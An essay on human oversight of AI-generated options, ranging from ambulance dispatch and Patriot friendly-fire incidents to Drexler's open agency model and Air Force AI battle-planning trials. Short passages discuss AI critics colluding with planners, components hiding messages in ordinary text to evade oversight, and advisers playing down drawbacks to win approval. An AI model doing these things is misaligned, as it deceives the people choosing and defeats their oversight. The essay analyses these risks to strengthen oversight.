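# Human Choice Among AI-Generated Options: Oversight Under Time Pressure and at Scale

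## How AI proposal and human choice are divided

In human choice among AI-generated options, an AI system produces candidate plans, targets, answers or lines of code, and a person picks one or approves the only one on offer. Armed forces use this arrangement to select targets, hospitals to read scans, insurers to settle claims and software firms to write code. The usual argument for it is that the machine provides speed while a person makes the final decision about what is worth doing. How much the person actually decides depends on who drew up the list of options, who shortened it, how long the person had to choose, and what happens if the person does nothing. The common phrase "human in the loop" leaves these details open.

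Suppose a caller reports chest pain, and a dispatcher must decide which ambulance to send and which hospital will receive the patient. The ambulance service has already set a goal, such as the shortest time to treatment that leaves no district without cover. A person or a system then works out the possible assignments. This step is option generation, which means producing the candidate plans, targets, answers or actions from which someone will choose. The next step is pre-filtering, which means removing or ranking candidates before the human decider sees them. There might be forty workable pairings of ambulance and hospital, of which the dispatcher's screen shows three. Those three are the menu, the set of options that reaches the human. A menu may hold only one option. The dispatcher chooses, and an order goes out to the crew. The sign-off is the recorded human act that lets an option take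 effect, whether it involves an hour of thought or a single click.

Engineers have ranked such arrangements for almost half a century. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled submersibles and their mechanical arms, and they proposed ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything. In the wording that later became standard, the computer at level 2 offers all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. From level 7 upward the human learns of the action only afterwards, if at all. Applied to the ambulance, the first six levels look like this:

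| Arrangement | Sets the goal | Generates options | Filters them | Chooses | Sends the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No computer help | Service | Dispatcher | Dispatcher | Dispatcher | Dispatcher |
| 2. Full list | Service | Software | Dispatcher | Dispatcher | Dispatcher |
| 3. Shortlist | Service | Software | Software | Dispatcher | Dispatcher |
| 4. One suggestion | Service | Software | Software | Dispatcher, who may look elsewhere | Dispatcher |
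| 5. Consent | Service | Software | Software | Software, if the dispatcher approves | Software |
| 6. Veto | Service | Software | Software | Software, unless the dispatcher objects in time | Software |

Levels 5 and 6 of the scale differ in what happens when a person doesn't respond. Level 5 requires consent, so the system does nothing until a person approves. Level 6 gives the person a veto, and the system acts unless they use it in time. If a dispatcher is distracted, an ambulance is delayed under consent but sent under veto.

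The goal column is the same at every level, which is what people mean when they say that values stay with humans. But from level 3 onward, the software applies the goal, as its designers wrote it down, every time it cuts the list. If they wrote "shortest driving time", the dispatcher may never see an ambulance that is two minutes farther away but has a cardiac specialist on board. The dispatcher still has formal authority (the right to decide) but has lost some real authority (effective control over what happens). Coverage, the probability that the menu still contains the option the decider would have judged best, has also fallen.

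A single scale also doesn't show which stages of a task are automated. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. The ambulance software might track every vehicle and estimate how ill each caller is with no human involvement, leave the selection to the dispatcher, and transmit the order automatically. "Level 3" would describe only one of these four stages. Rating the stages separately matters because a person with full control of the selection may still be relying on an analysis that nobody checked.

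Adding a person to a stage does not always improve it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that varied how a human and a computer divided a dynamic control task. Performance was worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. People who no longer carried out the task themselves also recovered less well when the automation failed. The experiment used a single laboratory task, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a dispatch room, but the result is evidence against assuming that human involvement can only help.

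### Consent and veto in the Patriot batteries of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can switch between requiring human consent and allowing a human veto. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three aircrew.

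The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew fired on a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery's equipment queried the track for the coded reply that identifies a friend and received none. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to launch.

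By that account, the battery's crew launched the missile themselves, but they acted on the computer's classification of the track. The computer used very broad criteria, which its programmers had based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado happened to fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had no codes loaded for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could refuse to fire, but they had very little means of checking the classification.

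The crew also had more time than they used. The inquiry board thought that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That is sound advice against a real anti-radiation missile, since a crew that waits may die, and it is hard to blame them for following it. But it means that doctrine, as well as physical limits, determined how long they took to decide.

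After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no engagement could begin until someone returned a launcher to ready. This in effect added a consent step to a veto system. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and detected the F-18 instead.

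The director had signed off without knowing it. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, arguing that the evidence to do so was available. Hawley thought this was hindsight. His reading seems fairer, because the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, and a veto is of little use to someone who does not realise that the time to use it has begun.

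Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on the denominator. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign, so the two involving friendly aircraft make up 18 percent. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, compared the same events with some 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot fire units, which gave the system millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very rare misclassification will eventually kill someone. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success, but criticised the use of a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attack, when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one.

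The board's remedy was more operator involvement and control. The Air Force went further and withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to request approval, so the rule in practice took Patriot out of the fight. He also grants that operators who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed by a mass of incoming missiles.

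### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, complained of the crews' "absolute trust in automation" and asked Hawley's laboratory to explain their behaviour. Such trust is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when the output is wrong. In Hawley's account, operators stop monitoring the system and do what it recommends.

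Relying on a machine can be reasonable. People don't recheck a pocket calculator, and if a dispatcher second-guessed every route, people would die. Reliance becomes a problem when trust stays fixed while the machine's reliability varies. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training never covered this. The crews did what the Army had taught them, so Hawley traces the bias beyond the operators to engineers, trainers and commanders, who had made some of their decisions years before 2003.

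Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had described the general pattern twenty years earlier, mainly in chemical plants and other process industries. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Automation makes both jobs harder. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the system fails and the task is harder than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to step in at once cannot do.

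Citing vigilance research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Her deeper objection is that if a firm installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the human monitor has no sound basis for deciding that one of the computer's decisions is wrong. She called this an "impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

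Patriot fits the pattern, though not perfectly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which admitted that some of the officers' skills for keeping track of the surrounding airspace "have atrophied". The briefing attributed this to twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles, so some of the loss came from narrow training rather than automation. Hawley comes closer to Bainbridge when he concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated" one, whatever mode is selected. He came to doubt that anyone knows what adequate training for such supervision would be.

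The same worry now applies to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own and sometimes stop to ask permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of these systems erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies of skill loss and over-reliance. It adds the problem of users having far too much to look at, which was mostly absent from Bainbridge's control rooms, where the operator had too little.

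### The review budget

A simple ratio captures the problem of too much. The review budget is the human time available divided by the number of items to be signed off:

**review budget = reviewer time ÷ number of items**

Suppose a supervisor has six hours in a shift to approve 240 ambulance assignments proposed by software, which leaves a minute and a half for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the supervisor can properly check 90 assignments and must approve the other 150 without one, or else give all of them less than half the attention they need. If the software proposes three times as many assignments, the time for each drops to 30 seconds, and an equally diligent supervisor can properly check only one in eight.

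In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put psychologists and computer scientists in roughly this position. Workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks, and felt better about the work. The researchers were studying how people experience oversight and what tools they want for it, so we can't tell from the workshops which approach caught more errors.

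The ratio can mislead because it is an average. By this measure the Patriot crews had ample time, with a handful of engagements spread over weeks, but Vane described their situation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When decisions arrive without warning, or a veto is possible only for a limited time, people have only the time between the proposal and its effect, and hours saved earlier in the shift don't add to it.

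The override rate is the share of AI proposals that reviewers reject or change. Organisations often cite it as evidence that their reviewers are paying attention, but it is a poor measure of review quality unless the AI's error rate is also known. If the ambulance supervisor rejects 12 of the 240 assignments, the override rate is 5 percent. The review would be flawless if those 12 were the only wrong assignments. If 48 were wrong, the supervisor caught at most a quarter of them, and caught none if the 12 rejected assignments were all sound.

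A reviewer also needs more than time. Faas and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and others: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. The people who attacked the Tornado had the power and, as far as anyone has suggested, the motivation, but they lacked the knowledge.

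Three questions matter for any workplace or army that relies on human sign-off. Do reviewers have enough time, both on average and at the critical moment, for the check that the sign-off is supposed to represent? Can a reviewer stop the action by refusing, without having to break a quota, disobey training or race a countdown? Which options did the software remove before anyone saw them? The last question is usually the hardest to answer from outside, because approval logs record what the person accepted or refused and normally omit the options that never reached the screen.

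## The case for letting AI propose and humans choose

The fullest defence of this arrangement is Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023). It proposes dividing the work among many AI systems, in what Drexler calls an open agency, so that people can read a plan before anything happens. He argues against building a single powerful agent that holds its own goals, makes plans nobody else can read and carries them out.

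Suppose an ambulance service has to decide where to build stations over the next ten years. Managers write the goal as a prompt, which can include a budget, constraints and examples of earlier plans. Several generative models (systems that produce text or designs on request) each draft a set of plans. Other AI systems look for flaws in the drafts. One might check the traffic forecasts, while another looks for districts where ambulances would take too long to arrive. The service's board picks a plan with help from these systems. Separate AI agents then handle permits, building schedules and hiring, each with a limited task and budget, while monitoring systems report back so that people can revise the plan.

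In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler says explicitly that humans should choose, advised by AI systems that compete to identify problems. He thinks this would be safe even if nobody could guarantee the good behaviour of any single component, because no component has all three jobs of setting the goal, making the plan and carrying it out. In his view, safety also doesn't depend on the components being weak, so any of the roles could go to an arbitrarily capable model.

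### Drexler's premises and the replies to them

The design depends on one party being able to plan while another chooses. Drexler's evidence is that human organisations already work this way. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his views, he describes planning teams that draw up alternatives, decision-makers who compare them and units that carry out limited tasks. People have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although nobody involved understood the whole project. He had argued earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that an AI system good enough to make excellent decisions is also good enough to suggest excellent options, so leaders gain little by handing over the final choice as well.

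A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* compared the idea to Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials with fixed roles serve goals that others set. The comparison is apt, but Weber also warned that a political master facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts. Another commenter objected that systems with many parts, such as corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies, can be very hard to redirect. Such a system can drift toward bad outcomes even if every part behaves well.

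Drexler has a partial answer. A corporation resists change partly because its staff have jobs to protect, and a model that drafts one plan and stops has no job. But another reader replies that the problem can arise without such a motive. If a planning system scores better when it has more money to work with, there is steady pressure towards plans with larger budgets, even when each component is mostly well behaved.

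Drexler also assumes that people's values enter through both the goal they state and the proposal they select. One commenter doubted that the selection contributes much. If people could read four billion proposals and pick one, their pick would convey only 32 bits, or 4 bytes, about what they want, because four billion is about 2³². A serious proposal contains kilobytes of detail. Real menus are far shorter, and picking one of three equally likely options conveys 1.6 bits. A supervisor who approves 95 percent of proposals conveys less than 0.3 bits per decision on average. The commenter suggested that people instead give repeated feedback by comparing two drafts at a time, with the plan changing in response.

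A yes-or-no choice conveys only one bit of information, but that bit can matter enormously, as when someone refuses to start a war. A refusal doesn't tell the planner what the person wanted instead, though, so people have to convey most of what they care about through the goal they give it. A page of careful instructions carries thousands of times more information than a click.

AI critics make up for scarce human time. A board with ten hours to review 200 plans has three minutes for each. If critics cut the list to five, the board has two hours for each, and it can check the flaws the critics found instead of looking for them itself. This works only if the critics don't cooperate with the planners to deceive the board. The deception fails if even one critic exposes a bad plan, and Drexler thinks developers can prevent such cooperation by using many systems with different training and opposed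 objectives, restricting communication between them, and giving each little knowledge of the wider situation.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, is less sure. The components might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, or coordinate without messages by working out how the others are likely to reason. He mentions countermeasures such as paraphrasing what passes between components and testing whether changes to a system's written reasoning change its behaviour.

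Critics can also miss the same flaws without any deception. Suppose each of three critics misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if they learned from the same data and miss the same cases, all three still miss it one time in ten. How much the extra critics help depends on how different they are, which a buyer may find hard to establish.

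Finally, Drexler finds it reassuring that most outputs are discarded. A plan that nobody picks does no damage, and he suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. This is an advantage over an agent that acts on its first bad idea, but it only guards against accepting bad plans. Critics who reject 195 of 200 plans may also reject the one the board would have liked best, which reduces coverage without anyone noticing. An open agency could at least keep the rejected plans and let the board read a random sample of them, which would show how often the critics discard something good.

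### Slow tasks, fast tasks and the price of keeping people

Drexler says the open agency model fits best when a task needs many skills over a long time, like building a factory or developing a drug. For board games and driving, which require quick successive decisions, he thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic. So the model suits choosing sites for ambulance stations but probably not dispatching ambulances. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he lists launching defensive missiles among the tasks where a computer's response time is a crucial advantage, so the model doesn't fit the Patriot crews' one-minute decisions either.

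Drexler still expects people to keep control of strategy, and offers two ways to reconcile this with speed. One is to approve a conditional plan in advance. American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy allows for an immediate strike. People then make the judgement long before the event, and its quality depends on how well they foresaw the circumstances. The other is for a leader under time pressure to scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make "a quick, gut choice". This is the weakest part of his case, because a leader who has time only for a gut choice cannot check whether the options are excellent and must rely on whoever wrote the menu.

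An exchange under the 2023 post shows how pressure for speed can lead to removing humans from decisions. One reader worried that an open agency would decide too slowly to defeat a hostile AI. A defender of the approach answered that another AI system could judge plans against a model of human preferences, so that the whole process would run in real time, at perhaps 10 to 20 times the usual hardware cost. The first reader, who had thought that actual humans would make each decision, withdrew the objection.

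Carlsmith's broader concern is that developers could probably reach a given level of ability sooner and more cheaply if they didn't require readable reasoning and could train all the parts together. His best guess is that open agencies will eventually come with a significant "tax". He adds that this may sometimes be worth accepting, because customers may want systems they can inspect and steer, and because even occasional, expensive work from trusted AI would help with safety research. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says that Drexler writes little about what happens when people would want agents anyway.

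Drexler answers that the benefit of giving up control shrinks as decisions become more important, so senior people will refuse to do it. That seems plausible for a head of government. It is less convincing for a department whose managers have to report the cost of every case, where the human reviewer may be the largest remaining expense.

### Whether facts and values separate

The division of labour would be easy to defend if machines could settle questions of fact and people could settle questions of value. The security writer Bruce Schneier comes close to this view in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). If an AI system were better than a doctor at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, patients would want the system, because the question has a correct answer. In chess, computers overtook the best humans, then for a while a human with a computer could beat either alone, and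 now the best computer wins without human help. Schneier expects the same for factual tasks generally, but he expects people to keep decisions in which values conflict, such as immigration policy, or one person's right to play music against a neighbour's right to quiet. Once people have settled the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

Keith Douglas, a reader of the essay, asked what happens when someone claims that an AI system is better than people at some ethical question. Many people once thought that machines could not play chess at grandmaster level. If humans make the value judgements only because they are better at it than machines, they may not keep that role for long.

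Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives a reason for letting humans choose that does not depend on their being better than AI. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, he considers someone choosing between life as an accountant and life as a musician. Accounting offers more financial security and music more artistic pleasure, and no common scale measures both. The person may conclude that neither job is better. If the jobs were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par".

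When options are on a par, there is no correct answer for a machine to find. Kozlovski argues that people settle such a choice by making a commitment, for example to being someone who puts art before security, and that this commitment gives them a reason they did not have before. Anyone who adopted an algorithm's answer instead would give up a part in deciding who they are. He extends the argument to companies and societies, which also have to decide what they stand for.

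Kozlovski's argument is convincing for choices about careers and marriage, but it gives less support to case-by-case sign-off at work. People who call an ambulance want the service to treat similar callers alike, not a dispatcher who expresses a personal commitment about whose pain matters more. For institutions, the argument mainly supports having accountable people set the policy. It has little bearing on whether someone should also approve each application of it.

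Schneier's boundary is also less clear than it looks. A program that reads scans produces something like a probability, and someone has to weigh missed cancers against needless biopsies to decide whether a 3 percent chance of cancer is enough to call a patient back. Another reader of the essay similarly argued that a society could reasonably find deaths caused by self-driving cars less acceptable than deaths caused by human drivers, even if self-driving cars killed fewer people overall.

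Pre-filtering raises the same problem for every menu. Suppose that the planning models offer the ambulance service four plans with the same cost:

| Plan | Average response (minutes) | Response in the slowest district (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 30 |
| B | 8 | 20 |
| C | 9 | 15 |
| D | 9 | 22 |

The software can drop plan D without making a value judgement, because plan B is better on both measures. To rank the rest, it has to weigh the typical caller against the worst-served one. Suppose it adds the average response time to some fraction of the slowest district's response time and picks the plan with the lowest total. Plan A wins with a fraction of 0.05, B with 0.15, and C with 0.3. If the board sees only the winner, whoever set the fraction, perhaps a programmer who thought of it as a technical setting, has already made the value judgement.

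Drexler anticipates part of this objection. He recommends that AI advisers offer only Pareto-optimal options, which means dropping an option only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The people choosing then make the trade-offs. But this filter removes too few options as the number of measures grows. If 1,000 plans have random scores on unrelated measures, about seven survive on average with two measures, and more than 150 survive with five. Nobody can compare 150 plans in an afternoon, so someone has to shorten the list further by giving some measures more weight than others. Choosing what to measure is also a value judgement. If nobody measures crew rest, for example, the filter could remove Plan D even if it is the one that lets crews sleep.

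Drexler also wants AI design systems to use models of human approval and disapproval, which might learn from sources such as law, history and philosophy. One use of these models would be to drop options with bad side effects that people would predictably reject. This is sensible, and a human assistant would also leave out a plainly monstrous plan, but it means that the filter applies value judgments before any person sees the options. His best safeguard is that the system should consult people when it predicts that an option will concern them but can't predict whether they would approve. Designers who followed this rule would send people a longer list that included contested options as well as popular ones.

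### What someone gains by writing the menu

In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much power a person gets from controlling a proposal that others can only accept or reject. They studied referendums on public spending, in which voters who reject the official proposal get a fixed fallback.

Suppose a city council spends 20 million a year on ambulances and would ideally spend 50 million. The ambulance chief wants 100 million, and only the chief can propose a new budget. The council judges a budget only by how far it is from 50 million, and it approves any proposal that is no further away than current spending. Since current spending is 30 million below its ideal, it will accept anything from 20 million to 80 million. The chief proposes 80 million and gets it. Although the council voted freely and in its own interest, it is no better off than before.

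Now suppose the existing contract is about to expire, so refusing means spending nothing. The status quo is then 0, which is 50 away from the council's ideal, so the council will accept anything up to 100 and the chief gets everything. The council has the same preferences and the same right to refuse as before, but refusing now leaves it with a worse outcome.

Time pressure works in the same way. With the status quo back at 20 million, suppose that rejecting a plan also causes a delay as bad for the council as being another 10 million from its ideal. Rejection is now as bad for the council as being 40 million from its ideal, so it accepts anything up to 90 million. For each additional million that the delay is equivalent to, the chief can propose another million, up to 100 million.

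| Situation | What the council accepts | Result | Distance from its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo of 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Status quo of 20, refusal causes a delay worth 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Status quo of 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Status quo of 20, council can amend at a cost of 10 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Status quo of 20, rival proposer whose ideal is 0 | The closer of two offers | 50 | 0 |

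The council can recover its position if it can amend the proposal, as the last two rows show. If amending takes no effort, the council writes in 50, its ideal. If amending takes effort worth 10, the council will accept anything within 10 of its ideal, so the chief proposes 60. Even when amending takes a fair amount of effort, the right to amend helps the council far more than a right only to refuse. Under severe time pressure, though, amending may be so hard that the right is worthless.

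A rival proposer helps if the rival wants something different. If a finance director who would rather spend nothing can also make an offer, each has a reason to offer something closer to 50 than the other does, until both offer 50. If the rival is a second ambulance chief who also wants 100, neither has any reason to undercut the other and the council still gets 80. Likewise, two AI planners that are copies of one model, or that were trained towards the same target, can offer a person many options without giving them much of a choice.

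This matters even if an AI planner has no desire for a bigger fleet, because the planner optimises a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people care about. If designers score plans by response time and ignore cost, the highest-scoring plan may be the one at 100, which is also what the chief wants. But the planner may not be as strategic as the chief. If it minimises response times and has no information about the council, it will propose 100 even when the status quo is 20, and the council will refuse. It will offer 80 only if its developers have also rewarded it, perhaps unintentionally, for getting plans approved.

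Drexler analysed this difference in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Write p for the probability that the client follows a piece of advice, V for the value of the result if they do and V₀ for the value if they don't. An adviser that developers optimise for results maximises

**p × V + (1 − p) × V₀**

Whenever V is greater than V₀, this score rises with p, so the adviser can raise it by making the advice more persuasive. Say a plan is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. An honest description that persuades the client 40 percent of the time scores 4, while one that plays down the plan's drawbacks and persuades them 90 percent of the time scores 9. Drexler's remedy is to score the adviser on V alone, the value of the result given that the client follows the advice. Both descriptions then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by playing down the drawbacks.

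The remedy is sound but limited, because the V in the formula is still the proxy. An AI planner that follows the formula proposes 100 every time. The council can refuse when it has time and the status quo is 20, but it will accept in an emergency, when the status quo is 0. So urgency can hurt the person choosing even when the adviser is completely honest. A spread of options, such as 30, 50, 70 and 100, would protect the council much better, and Drexler recommends such spreads for this kind of advice.

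He also acknowledges that if developers succeed by attracting demand for their systems' output, appealing advice will often displace good advice, as he thinks already happens with news. A company that measures its product by how often users click "approve" has put p back into the formula, even if its engineers didn't intend to.

### Formal and real authority

In the spending example, the council knows exactly what it wants and what each proposal contains, but reviewers often lack this knowledge. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 model of this problem introduced the distinction between formal and real authority. A simplified version of the model is enough here.

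A principal has to choose a project and has the final say. With probability E she learns enough to identify the best one, which is worth 1 to her. If she doesn't, she relies on an agent, who is informed with probability 0.9 and picks a project worth 0.6 to her. If neither is informed, nothing happens and she gets 0. Her expected payoff is

**E × 1 + (1 − E) × 0.9 × 0.6**

which simplifies to 0.54 + 0.46E. The table shows what happens as she gets busier:

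| Chance that she is informed (E) | Her expected payoff | Her payoff without an agent | Decisions that follow her own judgement | Decisions that follow the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.908 | 0.8 | 80% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.770 | 0.5 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.586 | 0.1 | 10% | 81% |

She signs off every project in every row, so her formal authority never changes. Her real authority falls to an eighth of what it was, while her payoff falls by only about a third, so someone who watched only the results could easily overlook how much control she had lost. Rubber-stamping is still her best available response to having no time. At E = 0.1 she would get 0.1 on her own, so the agent has become far more valuable to her just as she has stopped being able to check what it does.

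Much of this applies to AI, because an uninformed reviewer who accepts a decent proposal usually does better than one who picks at random, whether a person or a program wrote the proposal. In the AI case, the figure of 0.6 represents how well the proxy matches what the principal wants. For a principal with E = 0.1, improving the proxy so that the agent's projects are worth 0.9 raises her payoff from 0.586 to 0.829. To get the same gain from review alone, she would have to be informed roughly 63 percent of the time. An organisation that can't afford more reviewers may therefore do better by improving the goal it gives the system.

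Aghion and Tirole's human agents also choose how hard to work. If the principal overrules them often, they stop looking for good projects, so she can benefit from being too busy to interfere. Software doesn't get discouraged, so one of the best arguments for leaving a subordinate alone doesn't apply to an AI system, and more informed review of its work has little drawback beyond the reviewers' time and any delay.

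Two other assumptions make the table too optimistic. In the model, an informed principal can choose any project, but a reviewer can choose only from the menu. Suppose the menu includes the best project 70 percent of the time and the reviewer otherwise settles for one worth 0.6. At E = 0.8, the expected payoff drops from 0.908 to 0.812, even though the reviewer is as well informed as before.

The principal also knows when she is uninformed. The Patriot crew had no such warning when they trusted a wrong label on a screen. The 0.6 may not stay fixed, because a system's designers learn about errors in the proxy partly from informed reviewers who reject its proposals, and at E = 0.1 there are few such rejections. If conditions changed and the agent's projects became worth only 0.3, the principal's payoff would fall from 0.586 to 0.343, but nine times out of ten she would still approve whatever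 the agent proposed.

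## US Air Force trials of AI battle planning

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials in which software wrote candidate battle plans and officers chose among them. Each two-week trial is called a "Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming", or DASH. Programmers from industry and the Air Force build prototype tools in Las Vegas, working with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The military calls a candidate plan a "course of action". For a bomber raid, it might include a route, the refuelling and reconnaissance aircraft the bomber needs, and the timing of each.

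The trials follow an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which are for battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) explains that each decision feeds into the next. Battle managers decide what to do about an object of interest, then which weapon or other asset to use, and then what supporting steps the operation needs. The three trials in 2025 addressed these decisions one at a time.

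In DASH 1, in April 2025, American and Canadian crews fought a simulated battle with their ordinary tools and then a similar one with the new software. Five teams of programmers took part, one from the squadron that hosted the trial. According to the official results in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews made decisions seven times faster with the new tools, which produced three times as many valid solutions with about the same error rate as people. The crews used the new tools in their second battle, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

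In DASH 2, in July 2025, seven teams had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon for a given target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a smaller example from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads the trials, in which people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about 8 seconds.

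That works out to 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave much lower figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He said recommendations came sixteen times faster, with thirty times as many solutions. General Claude may have been describing a single problem while Colonel Ohlund was giving an average, but neither explained how the team measured speed.

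In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", and that the tools could write plans in under a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

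The 2026 trials have so far produced less data. In May the Air Force ran a larger trial, MASH, in which three tools from different vendors passed their results to one another so that a single run covered all three decisions. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* quotes a captain who estimated that the software let the captain's team complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one. The release gives no validity rate. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still "ongoing" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* covers another trial, in July 2026, but gives no figures for speed, validity or errors.

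### What counts as a viable plan

The Department of War described the software's accuracy in DASH 2 as "on par with human performance". General Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans were not "completely viable", and that the errors were subtle rather than blatant. Both statements can be true, because software that errs as often as people do still produces more bad plans if it writes more plans. If both got 30% of their plans wrong, ten human plans would include three bad ones and 300 software plans would include 90. Subtle errors also take more expertise to find than blatant ones.

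In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general's example was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The squadron's commander had already explained such mistakes in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), saying that the Air Force had not given the software weather variables, which a person would consider without prompting.

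DASH 3 did not settle whether the tools had overcome this problem. Its simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced the effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, a practice the military calls "white carding". If the evaluators scored plans without regard to cloud, a plan with the same infrared mistake could have counted among the 97 percent. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but that doesn't rule out this kind of error, because a plan that ignores cloud doesn't invent anything.

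The Air Force has not published its definition of "viable and tactically valid". In DASH 1 the software had to find actions that were "possible, permissible, and desirable", and "viable" seems closest to "possible". A workable plan can still risk more aircraft than the commander would accept, or use up missiles the force will need the next day. A menu that contains only viable plans can therefore still have poor coverage.

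The human score of 48 percent also needs context, much of which Ohlund supplied in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The participants worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents, and often forgot or misremembered the contents when making decisions.

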